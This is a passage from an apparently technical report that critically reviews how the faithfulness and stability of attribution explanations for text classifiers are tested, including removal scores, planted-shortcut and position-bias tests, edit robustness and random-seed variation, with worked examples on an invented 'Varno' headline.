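KernelSHAP's lead also needs qualifying, because Zafar and colleagues computed its scores by replacing tokens with the same "unknown word" token they used in the test. KernelSHAP had therefore already measured something close to what the test measures, while gradient methods had not. Edin and colleagues list this among the existing criticisms of removal scores: each score is close to being an attribution method itself, and may partly measure how similar other methods are to it.

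Results for gradient methods depended heavily on how the program reduced each token's vector to one number. The table uses the vector's length. When the program used gradient × input (the sum of products) instead, the figure for integrated gradients on SST2 went from 38% to 71%, which is worse than random. A supplier who says only that "integrated gradients passed a faithfulness test" has left out a choice that can reverse the result.

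### The untrained-model test

Zafar and colleagues then tested whether a good removal score depends on training. They kept each encoder and replaced the weights of the small classification network with random ones. Attributions for the resulting model still tended to beat random scores. For BERT on SST2, changing the label required removing 26% of tokens with KernelSHAP, 41% to 43% with the gradient methods, and 49% with random scores. On financial headlines, only KernelSHAP beat random scores, requiring the removal of 56% of tokens rather than 73%.

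A model with a random classification network is still a function of its input, and some words affect its output more than others. A faithful explanation should identify those words and therefore beat random scores, so this result does not prove that the attributions are meaningless.

The model was also far from untrained, because its encoder kept everything it had learned in pretraining, and in some cases fine-tuning had adjusted the encoder's last two layers. SST2's two labels are almost equally common, so guessing would be right about half the time, but BERT with a random classification network was right only 21% of the time. It must therefore have been separating positive sentences from negative ones and giving most of them the opposite label. DistilRoBERTa, whose random weights happened to give most sentences the correct label, reached 80%.

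The test shows that a good removal score is no evidence that the classifier learned anything sensible in fine-tuning. Zafar and colleagues recommend reporting an untrained model's score next to the trained model's, which would make this visible. They leave a more demanding version of the test, which would also randomise the encoder, to later work.

The overlap between explanations counts against some methods more than others. Zafar and colleagues compared the top quarter of tokens in texts that the trained and untrained models labelled the same. The Jaccard similarity, averaged over all 16 combinations of encoder and dataset, was 0.69 for gradient saliency, 0.64 for SmoothGrad, 0.50 for integrated gradients and 0.29 for KernelSHAP. Two random selections of that size would have a similarity of about 0.14. For gradient saliency, the overlap was about as large as between two fully trained models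 that differed only in their random seed.

One example is a headline about Nokia shares falling by half since the start of the year. Saliency selected the same eight tokens from both models: "down", "friday", "shares", "euros", "nokia", "hit", a comma and a full stop. A reader would find "down" and "shares" reassuring, but they were just as prominent when the network that turned the encoder's vectors into a label was random. Both models used the same encoder, so the scores may describe it accurately, but an auditor can learn little from them about what the finished classifier learned to do with the encoder's output.

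### Texts with missing words

The most common objection to removal tests is that a text with missing words is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A model fine-tuned on complete headlines was never trained to classify headlines with half their words replaced by mask tokens. If its confidence falls, the cause may be the loss of important evidence or just the unfamiliar input.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) turns the objection into two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first, agreement, is that the scores predict how the output changes when someone alters the input, within a stated tolerance. The second, validity, is that the model's training covered inputs altered in that way. A removal test on an ordinary classifier checks agreement but leaves validity in doubt.

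Defenders of removal tests have several replies. Edin and colleagues point out that a text that looks like nonsense to a person can still be a good test, because the question is how the model behaves. BERT also saw mask tokens throughout pretraining, though far fewer at a time than in the 2021 experiments, which often removed more than half of a headline. Comparing the results with those from hiding the same number of random words also helps, because both texts have equally many gaps. This does not fully solve the problem, since hiding a full stop may disturb the model differently from hiding a verb.

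Another response is to fill the gap with plausible words. Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacing an absent feature with a fixed reference from averaging the output over the values the feature could take, given the remaining features. For text, a language model could supply the alternatives. Suppose it assigns probability 0.6 to "rises" and 0.4 to "falls" after "Varno profit", and the classifier's outputs for the two headlines are 0.94 and 0.05. The weighted average is 0.58, so the comprehensiveness of "rises" would be 0.36, compared with 0.08 when a mask token was used. The completed headlines are ordinary text, but the score now also depends on the language model's predictions. The method can assign importance to a word that the classifier does not use, if that word helps the language model predict one that the classifier does use.

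In remove-and-retrain tests, which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, the experimenter removes the highest-ranked features from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on examples with gaps, the gaps in the test examples are no longer unfamiliar to it. But the score describes the new model rather than the original. Suppose "profit" and "rises" usually appear together, and the original classifier uses only "rises". A model trained without "rises" can learn to use "profit", and accuracy will hardly drop. The test would then count against an explanation that was correct about the original model. Retraining is better suited to finding which words carry information for a task than to checking the explanation of one decision.

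A developer can also train the deployed model to handle missing words. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, the company's own language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens. Its training hides anything from none to all of a text, so no amount of masking falls outside what it was trained on. Steerling-8B is not an encoder, but the researchers credit a 2024 paper with applying the same idea in fine-tuning. For a headline classifier, this would mean hiding a random share of the words in each training example while keeping its label.

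This is the best answer to the objection for a lender or hospital about to build a classifier, because the tested model is the one they will use. It comes too late for an auditor examining an existing classifier. It also secures only validity, and agreement can still fail because one number per word cannot represent words that overlap.

### Why scores do not carry over between models

Edin and colleagues show that a perfect explanation can get a poor score because of the model it explains. They compare two simple models with four inputs, all present. The inputs contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 to the output of the first model, and 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 to the output of the second. These numbers are the correct attributions. AOPC is the average drop in output as the inputs are removed one by one, starting with the largest. In the first model the output has fallen by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 after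 each removal, so the AOPC is 0.75. The second model's AOPC is 0.90. Both explanations are exactly right, and the scores differ only because the second model relies more heavily on a single input.

The same thing happens with real encoders. On a set of very short restaurant and business reviews, the best AOPC that any ranking of the words could achieve was typically about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and about 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the RoBERTa model and poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues correct for this by placing each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text:

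normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

For "Varno profit rises", the six possible orders of removal give values from 0.31 to 0.45. The Shapley order is the best of the six, so it scores 1, and the occlusion order scores 0.41. Longer texts have too many orders to try them all, so Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising ones at each step. With BERT on a data-centre processor, a small search takes about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and about ten minutes for one of 512 tokens.

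In a test of 12 models and eight attribution methods on five datasets, normalising the faithfulness scores often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations. Rank correlations between the old and new model orders were as low as 0.25. The order of methods within a single model changed much less, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99. Someone choosing an explanation method for one fixed classifier can therefore usually skip the extra computation that normalisation requires, but it is needed for comparing classifiers, even when the classifiers differ only in random seed.

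Edin and colleagues suspect that counting how many tokens must be removed before the label changes has the same weakness, because a model that relies on few words needs fewer removals. In the 2021 results for IMDB, using KernelSHAP, the label changed after removing 10% of tokens for BERT and 19% for RoBERTa. This difference is not good evidence that BERT's explanations were more faithful, although it is still reasonable to compare each figure with the random scores for the same model.

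Normalisation doesn't deal with missing words either. The highest and lowest possible scores come from the same texts full of mask tokens.

### Scores that disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and explanation infidelity can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Explanation infidelity is the squared-error measure. It checks whether the attributions of the removed words add up to the fall in the output:

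infidelity = average of [ (sum of *φ*ᵢ over the removed words) − ( *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without them) ) ]²

The result depends on which removals go into the average. If the program removes one word at a time from "Varno profit rises", occlusion has an infidelity of exactly zero and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.037. If it averages over all seven ways of removing one or more words, the Shapley values have the lower infidelity, 0.035 against 0.061 for occlusion.

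Shanklin and colleagues do not take such disagreements as a sign that all but one of the scores are broken. An attribution, they argue, does not come with a definite claim attached, and each score supplies one. Their analysis of eight scores produces three groups:

| Claim about the model | Scores that test it |
|---|---|
| The attributions predict how the output changes | Explanation infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
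| The output depends on the highlighted words | Comprehensiveness, AOPC |
| The highlighted words are enough to support the output | Sufficiency, insertion score |

An auditor who suspects that a classifier depends on a company's name should therefore check comprehensiveness. A high sufficiency score would not rule out this dependence, because the name can influence the output without being enough to produce it.

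Another difficulty with sufficiency, according to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), is that it captures the effect of the words left out. In "profit rises despite weak sales", the last three words might lower the probability of "positive". Keeping only "profit rises" could then raise that probability above its original value, which would make the score negative. Researchers use sufficiency to rank explanation methods, but it remains unclear what counts as a high or low value.

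Shanklin and colleagues make a convincing argument that makes the purpose of an explanation part of the test, but they prove only that reversals are possible, not how common they are on real texts. Their argument also leaves room for abuse, since a supplier can run several scores and report the one its method passes. A buyer can prevent that by fixing the score, the replacement token and the number of words before anyone runs the test.

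### Tests with a known answer

In a planted-shortcut test, the experimenter already knows what the model used, rather than inferring it from the model's outputs as with removal scores. Suppose someone adds a made-up word, "quorra", to a third of the training headlines and labels them all positive, regardless of their content. After fine-tuning, the experimenter adds "quorra" to clearly negative headlines and checks whether the predicted label changes to positive. If it does, the model relies on the planted word, and a faithful explanation should rank that word first. In a text of 20 tokens, random scores would rank it first 5% of the time.

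The check on negative headlines is essential, since a method might miss the planted word simply because the model never learned to use it. The experimenter can also add "quorra" to headlines for a second model whose training did not link the word to any label. A method that still highlights the word is reacting to its oddity.

A method that fails such a test is a poor choice for an auditor looking for improper cues. Passing is weaker evidence in the method's favor, because a single decisive word is about the easiest cue to find. A harder test would plant two words, either of which is enough for a positive label. Occlusion would miss both whenever they appeared together, because removing one would leave the other to produce the label. Ordinary texts are harder still, because their evidence is spread over many words.

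Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, take the opposite approach and use data with no pattern for the model to learn. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and labelled them at random. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a more recent encoder, ten times each on three such datasets. As intended, the models did no better than chance. Over many sequences, an explanation method without positional bias should then rank each position highest about equally often.

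Kamp and colleagues found clear biases in the six methods they tested. They measured each method's bias as its distance from an even spread, from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the maximum). For BERT, gradient saliency had the strongest position bias on all three datasets, at 0.39 to 0.53, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for LIME and 0.11 to 0.23 for integrated gradients. For ModernBERT on strings of full stops and commas, saliency was strongly biased towards the beginning of the text, while integrated gradients selected full stops more often than commas. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on average but a stronger bias towards particular tokens.

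These figures combine the position biases of the method with those of the model, since a network fine-tuned on noise may still respond more to some positions than to others. Kamp and colleagues try to separate the two by comparing methods on the same models. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method whose chosen positions differed most from the others' also had the least even spread. This suggests much of the bias comes from the method, although the other methods could agree and still be wrong.

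Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reveal any of this. Where Kamp and colleagues checked them, both were close to zero for every method, including saliency. The comprehensiveness score is accurate, because removing the top token made no difference. But a sufficiency score near zero would normally count as excellent, and here it is misleading. Keeping one token preserved the model's confidence only because there was no confidence to lose. Reading the two scores together avoids mistaking this for a good result.

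In a more realistic experiment, Kamp and colleagues trained the same encoders to recognise texts that describe causes and effects. Each positive text contained three causal sentences, and every set of three appeared in all six orders. The models were almost always right, with F1 scores above 0.98. Position bias was much smaller than in the other experiment, between 0.01 and 0.11 for ModernBERT on positive texts. BERT's explanations leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially in texts that contained no causal statement. The bias scores are not quite comparable, because this experiment had three positions and the other had 20, but the results suggest that bias matters most when the model has little evidence to go on. A clinician or investor should be most careful with highlights on a text that contains nothing relevant to the label, because the method still ranks some word highest.

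### Recent results for encoders

Newer attribution methods do better on removal tests than older ones. Han and colleagues compared their method, Contrast-CAT, with 11 others based on attention, relevance propagation or the network's internal activations. They used a BERT classifier for each of four sets of reviews and removed between 10% and 90% of the tokens. Contrast-CAT came first on every dataset. When they removed the highest-ranked tokens first, it beat the best competitor by an average factor of 1.30 on AOPC and 2.25 on a score based on the logarithm of the remaining probability. When they removed the lowest-ranked tokens first, the factors were 1.34 and 1.03.

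Contrast-CAT compares a text's activations with those of 30 reference texts for which the label in question is very unlikely, producing one set of token scores per reference text. It then tests each set by deleting the top-scoring tokens, discards the sets with weaker results and averages the rest. So the method uses one removal test to select its explanations and another to evaluate them. This is legitimate if a user wants to know which words lower the label's probability when deleted. But the method's lead over other methods is weaker evidence that its explanations are faithful in any broader sense, and a planted-shortcut test would be a more independent check.

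SHAP also does better than attention weights. *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (Firmawan and Darnoto, July 2026) compared the two on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, using film reviews and tweets labelled for hate speech. Masking the top five tokens changed BERT's confidence in the film reviews by an average of 42.7% when SHAP chose the tokens and 28.4% when attention did. On the tweets, the figures were 33.8% and 21.3%. SHAP did better for every encoder on both datasets, whether one, three or five tokens were masked.

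The comparison has no random scores and only one training run per model, and SHAP again has an advantage because it is built on masking. Some effects are also surprisingly large. Masking one token in film reviews that average 231 tokens changed BERT's confidence by 18.4%, a result worth replicating independently. Firmawan and Darnoto conclude that explanations are most faithful for DeBERTa, the most accurate of the four encoders, but their uncorrected scores cannot support that ranking, for the reason Edin and colleagues give.

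With normalised scores, Edin and colleagues found large, unexplained differences between models. On longer Yelp reviews, DecompX, the best method they tested, reached a comprehensiveness of 0.75 out of 1 for a BERT model trained on film reviews, but only 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same kind of data. They suspect that the way RoBERTa combines words fits the assumptions of current methods less well. Whatever the cause, a hospital or bank cannot assume that a method that worked well on one encoder will work on another, even for the same task.

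### From test results to an ordinary text

All these figures are averages over many texts, so they don't show that the explanation of any particular sentence is faithful. KernelSHAP averaged 22% on SST2, but some sentences needed many more removals. Good results on similar models and texts make a method a reasonable choice, but a user should also test it on a given text before relying on what it highlights there.

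If the screen highlights "rises" and "beating" in "Varno profit rises 12%, beating forecasts", a program can mask those two words and compare the result with that of masking each of the 14 other pairs. Including the original headline, this takes 16 runs of the model, or about a third of a second. For a longer text with five highlighted words, comparing them with 100 random sets of five would take about two seconds. If masking the highlighted words lowers the probability more than masking almost all the alternatives, the user may conclude that this model's output for this text depends on them more than on most other words when mask tokens replace the words. Repeating the comparison with ordinary words as replacements would show whether the result depends on the mask token.

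The conclusion would not extend to unshaded words. An investor who wants to know whether the company's name also influenced the label should test this directly by substituting other names, rather than assume that an unshaded name had no influence.

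## Do explanations stay the same when the text is slightly edited?

A removal test checks the explanation of one exact wording, but the same facts can reach a classifier in many wordings. A clerk may mistype a word, or an applicant may tidy up a form and resubmit it. If the label stays the same, most people would expect the reasons to stay the same too. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) do not consider an explanation credible if a rounding error of a few per cent in a customer's reported income is enough to replace the main reason for a decision. They tested tree-based models on tables of business data. With text, expecting the reasons to stay the same is reasonable only in some cases.

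### When the explanation ought to change

Suppose the headline has a typo and reads "Varno profit rsies 12%, beating forecasts". A reader would barely notice, but the tokenizer has no token for "rsies" and would probably split it into pieces whose vectors have little to do with rising. The classifier might then get most of its evidence from "beating" and still output "positive". In that case, a faithful explanation would have to move the darkest shading to "beating", and an explanation that kept it on "rsies" would be wrong even though it was stable.

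Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed that models do switch evidence in this way. They built a two-stage classifier in which one network selects about 20% of the words in a sentence and another sees only those words, so the words that reach the final stage are known without an attribution method. They then searched for synonym substitutions that kept the label but changed the selection. By replacing 10% of the words, they found a version with the same label but a completely different selection for 31.8% of film-review sentences, even counting synonyms as the same word. With 20% replaced, the figure was 50.5%.

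Several studies from around 2022 searched for small edits to a text that keep the model's label but change the explanation. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues, 2022) reports edits that largely disturbed the explanation for up to 86% of the texts tested. Ordinary typing errors would do this less often, because these studies deliberately searched for the worst edit. Ju and colleagues point out that the explanation method may have correctly reported a change in the model's reasoning, so these results do not prove that the method is unreliable, although they are often read that way. An unchanged label is very weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same, since a two-label classifier that reasoned at random would still repeat its answer half the time.

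Sometimes the explanation should move with the text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) separates explanations that should stay fixed when the input is transformed (invariance) from those that should undergo the same transformation (equivariance). If someone deletes "Varno", "rises" becomes the second word instead of the third, and its shading should move with it.

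### The Workday experiment

In a study presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Workday asked whether companies that replace encoders with decoders get more stable explanations. They compared BERT and RoBERTa with four decoders (two Qwen 2.5 and two Llama 3.1 models) on film-review sentences (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and full-length film reviews (IMDB).

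They took 200 texts from each dataset and edited each in six ways: swapping neighbouring characters, deleting characters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, shuffling nearby words, and translating the text into German and back. They applied each edit at three severities (5%, 10% and 20% of the characters or words), for 18 settings in total. Severity has no clear meaning for back-translation, which rewrites the whole text. Across six models and three datasets, this gave 64,800 comparisons.

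The explanations came from leave-one-out occlusion, which works the same way for both kinds of model. The main measure was the flip rate, the share of comparisons in which the highest-scoring word changed:

| Model | Parameters | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 41.3% | 42.2% | 59.0% | 47.5% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 28.2% | 50.4% | 60.7% | 46.5% |
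| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 14.8% | 12.7% | 16.8% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 14.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 14.6% | 5.1% | 15.9% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 10.2% | 3.1% | 11.5% | 8.3% |

The decoders averaged 12.5%, 73% lower than the encoders' 47.0%. Keeping only the edited texts whose label stayed the same barely changed the encoder figures, so label changes do not explain the gap.

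The kind of edit made an enormous difference:

| Edit | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 83.4% | 19.8% |
| Shuffling nearby words | 69.2% | 22.1% |
| Synonyms or back-translation | about 3% | about 2% |

The overall average implies a rate of roughly 60% for encoders after character edits. The two kinds of model barely differed on the edits meant to preserve meaning, which come closest to what most people mean by paraphrasing.

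The harsher settings go beyond slight edits. At 20%, the program would alter eight of the 41 characters in the Varno headline. But at 5%, it removes nothing from a sentence of fewer than 20 words, because it rounds down the number of words to remove. SST-2 sentences average about 19 words, so many of the comparisons there must have been between identical texts.

### Changes that the measurement forces

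Deleting words necessarily changes some explanations, because a deleted word cannot remain the top-ranked word. Randomly deleting 5%, 10% or 20% of the words removes the top-ranked word in about 12% of cases, on average across the three rates.

A larger problem is that the formula for the flip rate compares the position of the top word, not the word itself. Delete "Varno" from the headline, and the formula counts a flip even if "rises" has the highest score before and after, because it has moved from position three to position two. How many flips this produces is easy to work out. Suppose that an explanation always picks out the same word unless someone deletes it, and that this word is equally likely to be anywhere in a text of *n* words. After *k* random deletions, its position stays the same only if all the deleted words came after it, which has the probability

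(*n* − *k*) / [ *n*(*k* + 1) ]

For a 20-word text, losing one, two or four words gives flip rates of 53%, 70% and 84%, an average of 69%. For a 230-word review, the average is 96%. The encoders' actual rate of 83% lies between these averages, so it is about what a perfectly stable explanation would score if the program follows the published formula. Shuffling also changes words' positions, though how often depends on how far the program moves them.

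The program may not follow the formula. If it compares words instead, deletion forces only about 12% of flips, and most of the encoders' 83% would be real changes. The low rate for back-translation is some reason to suspect that the program compares words, since a paraphrase usually moves them around, unless the round trip through German returned many texts almost unchanged. But if it does compare words, the low rate for synonyms is puzzling, because replacing the top word with a synonym would count as a flip. The published figures are not enough to tell which comparison the program made.

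### Ties in very confident models

If the program compared positions, the decoders' flip rates are lower than expected. Llama 70B had a flip rate of 3.1% on AG News across all six types of edit. Even if all of those flips came from word deletion, the rate for deletion would be only 19%, far below the 69% expected from a stable explanation on a text of just 20 words. The top word must then nearly always have been close to the beginning of the text.

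Tied scores could produce this pattern. A very confident decoder may give "positive" a probability of 1.000 whichever word is missing. Every word then scores zero, and Zhang and colleagues break ties in favour of the leftmost word, so the program would report "Varno" as the most important word in the Varno headline. After almost any edit, the scores would tie again and the program would again report the first word. The flip rate would be close to zero, even though the explanation contains no information.

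Readers can't tell how often this happened, but anyone who repeats the study could count the texts whose highest score is below, say, 0.01. A better flip rate would exclude those texts and any that lost their top word in the edit, and would match each remaining word to its counterpart in the edited version. Reporting how many of the top five words stay in the top five would also help. When "rises" and "beating" have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can swap them. That counts as a complete flip, even though a screen that highlights both words would look the same. The Jaccard similarity of the two top-five lists would still be 1, and replacing one of the five words would lower it only to 0.67.

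### Doubts about the encoders

RoBERTa's label consistency, the share of edited texts that kept their original label, was 1.000, which is suspiciously high. Among hundreds of sentences that lost a fifth of their words, a working classifier should at least occasionally change the label. When Zafar and colleagues removed tokens from SST2 sentences at random, BERT's labels changed after an average of 61% of the tokens were gone, so some must have changed well before that point.

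A classifier that gives every text the same label would have perfect consistency. A pretrained encoder that was never fine-tuned can behave this way because the small network on top still has random weights. The study identifies its encoders only as the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and it does not report their accuracy or any details of fine-tuning. If RoBERTa was not fine-tuned, its occlusion scores would be tiny differences unrelated to the task, and almost any edit could reorder them. This is only a suspicion, but until it is ruled out, a bank with a properly trained RoBERTa classifier should not assume that its own explanations change half the time.

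### Size or architecture

Even if all the flip rates are right, the decoders may be more stable for some reason other than being decoders. The smallest decoder in the study has about 60 times as many parameters as BERT. Size seems to matter among the decoders, whose average flip rate falls from 14.9% at 7 to 8 billion parameters to 8.3% at 70 billion, so it could also explain some or all of the gap between decoders and encoders. Another possible reason is that the decoders, unlike the encoders, received their task as a written instruction.

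Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to architecture because Qwen 7B and Llama 8B have nearly the same flip rate. That comparison suggests that choosing between two similar decoders makes little difference. It includes no encoder, so it cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

*Seq vs Seq* provides the models needed for a proper test, with matching encoders and decoders in six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. It also includes encoders further trained with the decoder objective, and decoders further trained with the encoder objective. Someone could fine-tune each pair on the same examples and test both with the same text edits. If explanations of the 150-million-parameter decoder were as unstable as those of its matching encoder, the Workday result would mostly reflect model size.

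Zhang and colleagues use these rates to recommend models. They suggest 70-billion-parameter decoders for audit and compliance work, at 636 times the cost of BERT, and 7- to 8-billion-parameter decoders for customer-facing work, at 64 times the cost. They also warn that encoder explanations may not be consistent enough for the EU's AI Act. Because the encoder figures are in doubt, a lender would do better to measure how consistent its own classifier's explanations are before paying to switch.

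### The method's share of the instability

Some of the instability may come from occlusion itself, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) helps to show. The paper treats an explanation as a weighted sum of the model's outputs for every possible set of remaining words. If an edit changes those outputs by some total amount, the scores can change by at most that amount times a factor that depends on the method. For a text of *L* tokens, the factor is √(*L* + 1) for occlusion and √(2/*L*) for exact Shapley values, which is 4.6 and 0.32 respectively for 20 tokens.

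An occlusion score depends on only two model outputs, so a disturbance to either one passes directly into the score, whereas disturbances partly cancel in the average that produces a Shapley value. But the bounds from Lin and colleagues describe worst cases, and they call them conservative. When they measure the disturbance by the largest change in any single output, the bounds multiply it by the same factor for both methods. KernelSHAP also adds sampling noise, so switching from occlusion to KernelSHAP with a few hundred samples could easily make the scores less stable.

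The stability of an explanation also depends on the model. Lin and colleagues prove that explanations change less when the model's output varies smoothly with its input. In their experiments, training with a standard penalty on large weights made Shapley explanations more stable. Those experiments made small numerical changes to wine measurements and images, and a typing error that splits a word into different tokens changes the input much more.

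### Other studies of encoders

The measure used to compare two explanations can matter as much as the method used to compute them. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, searched for edits that would change LIME's explanations of DistilBERT while keeping the predicted class. In one description of symptoms, they replaced "lot" with "lots" and "vomit" with "puked". "Heartburn" still had by far the largest weight, but the similarity between the two explanations ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 depending on the measure.

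Across 50 symptom descriptions, the search reduced the Jaccard similarity between explanations to 50% in 98% of attempts. When Burger and colleagues gave partial credit for replacing a word with a similar one, only 8% of attempts still succeeded. Much of the apparent instability therefore came from the replacement word appearing in the explanation in place of the original. However, the correction may go too far because it compares word vectors, which are often close for opposites that occur in similar sentences. An explanation that changed from "rises" to "falls" could count as nearly the same, although the difference would matter to an investor.

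In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that stability drops when they replace words with synonyms. However, their score averages the similarity between SHAP explanations of different texts with the same label, and never compares a text's explanation with that of its own edited version. For BERT on SST-2, the score fell from 0.110 to 0.095 after the replacements. Such low scores are unsurprising, because two favourable film reviews can praise different things in different words, so their explanations need not match. Sampling noise probably lowers the score further, since each explanation used only 100 model evaluations.

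There is little evidence on how ordinary edits affect explanations of ordinary encoders. Deliberate searches can find small edits that change the explanation, but it is unknown how often a typical typo does so in a well-trained classifier.

### Acting on an explanation that changes

Stability under editing is mainly evidence about whether certain words drove the output, and that evidence is indirect. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that a model can produce consistent but misleading explanations. Stability also matters to a loan applicant who wants to know what to change, because she will probably reword her application before resubmitting it, and advice that fitted the old wording may not fit the new one. It does not show whether "lives alone" is a sound medical reason. Nor does it show whether another equally good model would give the same reasons, because only the text is changed,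 not the model.

When an edit changes the explanation, a user can run a removal test on both versions to help determine whether the model or the explanation method is responsible. Suppose the top word is "rises" in the original headline and "beating" in the one with the typing error. If removing each of these words has the largest effect in its own version, both explanations are right and the model is sensitive to spelling, which an auditor should report as a fault in the classifier. If the test contradicts one of the explanations, the method is more likely at fault. For occlusion, the test has to remove several words together or replace them with ordinary words, so that it does not just repeat the original calculation.

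## How much do explanations change when only the random seed changes?

Unlike an editing test, a seed test keeps the text fixed and changes the model. Suppose an investment firm fine-tunes its headline classifier again with the same examples and settings but a different random seed. The seed usually controls the starting weights of the small network on top of the encoder, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. None of this has anything to do with companies or profits, so the firm has no reason to prefer one seed to another. If the retrained model gives the Varno headline the same label but highlights different words, the highlighting depended partly on chance.

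Experiments consistently find that explanations change when only the random seed changes, but they differ widely on how much. In one set of experiments, two fine-tuned models shared between about half and nine-tenths of their top-ranked tokens, depending on the encoder, the task and the explanation method. In another, different models' explanations of the same text were only weakly correlated. Part of this difference comes from how researchers selected the models and measured agreement.

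### Which models count as equally good

Two models are functionally equivalent only if they give the same output for every possible text, which retrained encoders practically never do. Functionally equivalent models have identical gradients, so two retrained models with different integrated gradients are different functions, even if they gave the same label to every test text.

Researchers therefore work with looser conditions. One is that the models belong to the same Rashomon set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) defines this set as all models whose error is within a margin ε of the best model's. Leo Breiman introduced the name to the field in 2001, taking it from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

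A statistical test can take the place of a chosen margin. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, call a group of models equivalent if the best accuracy *a* and the worst accuracy *b* do not differ significantly on *n* test texts:

*z* = |*a* − *b*| / √[ *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ], with *p* = (*a* + *b*)/2

The group passes if *z* is at most 1.96. The 200 models are copies of CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa, each fine-tuned with a different seed to separate opinion pieces from news on the website of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF. They were trained on 8,000 articles and tested on 1,000.

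| Group of models | Accuracy | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 93.1% to 96.6% | 5.01 |
| The 100 most accurate | 95.4% to 96.6% | 1.94 |
| The 100 closest in accuracy | 95.0% to 95.7% | 1.05 |

The paper's *p*-values for the most accurate groups don't match this formula, but recalculating *z* from the accuracies still puts the best 100 just inside the limit.

A test that finds no difference in accuracy between models does not show that they are equally accurate. With 1,000 test articles, models at this level of accuracy can differ by about 1.2 percentage points and still pass; with 10,000, they could differ by about 0.4 points. Bogaert and colleagues acknowledge that their definition depends on the size of the test set, but reply that a larger set only means training more models to find enough equivalent ones. A bank would probably do better to decide in advance how large a difference in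 accuracy matters to it and use that as the margin.

Equally accurate models can label the same text differently, so researchers usually compare explanations only where the labels match. This excludes few texts when there are two models, but with 100 models it excludes every text that even one of them labels differently, and those are likely to be the borderline cases. The results then apply to the clearer texts, although a loan officer is more likely to consult an explanation when a case is close.

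### How to compare two explanations

Suppose the original headline classifier and a retrained copy give these invented occlusion scores:

| Word | Varno | profit | rises | 12% | beating | forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Retrained model | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

"Rises" and "beating" have swapped places, but the two highest-ranked words are still the same pair, so the Jaccard similarity is 1. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of all six words, is 0.89. Pearson's correlation, which also accounts for the sizes of the scores, is 0.83. Both correlations are 1 for perfect agreement and average 0 for unrelated scores.

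Zafar and colleagues give a real example of a low Jaccard similarity. Two models rated a film-review sentence about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive, and gradient saliency picked out six tokens from each:

- First model: substance, rather, at, yarn, coloring, movie
- Second model: heart, tly, suspense, at, yarn, def

The tokenizer splits "deftly" into "def" and "tly". The two lists share "at" and "yarn" and contain ten distinct tokens in total, so their similarity is 2/10, or 20%. A reader could reasonably think from the second list, but not from the first, that the model had responded to praise for the film's craft. For another sentence, about "an infectious cultural fable", both models had the same top five tokens.

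Even random scores produce some overlap. If each explanation highlights a share *p* of the tokens at random, the expected overlap is *p*² of the text and the two lists together cover 2*p* − *p*², so the similarity is about

*p*² / (2*p* − *p*²) = *p* / (2 − *p*)

The similarity expected by chance is 1/7, or 14%, for top-quarter lists and 5% for top-tenth lists. A similarity of 20% between top-quarter lists is therefore barely better than chance.

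Jaccard similarity also makes the overlap between two lists look smaller than it is, because each mismatch adds two tokens to the denominator. Two lists of equal length with a similarity *J* share a fraction 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of their entries, so a similarity of 50% means that two-thirds of the tokens on one list are also on the other.

### Two models for each encoder and task

Zafar and colleagues trained each of their four encoders twice on each of their four datasets. The second model in each pair had the same settings but new random weights in the two layers added on top of the encoder. Each pair gave the same label to between 88% of texts (BERT on financial headlines) and 98% (BERT and DistilRoBERTa on full-length film reviews). On those texts, the average Jaccard similarity of the top-quarter lists was as follows:

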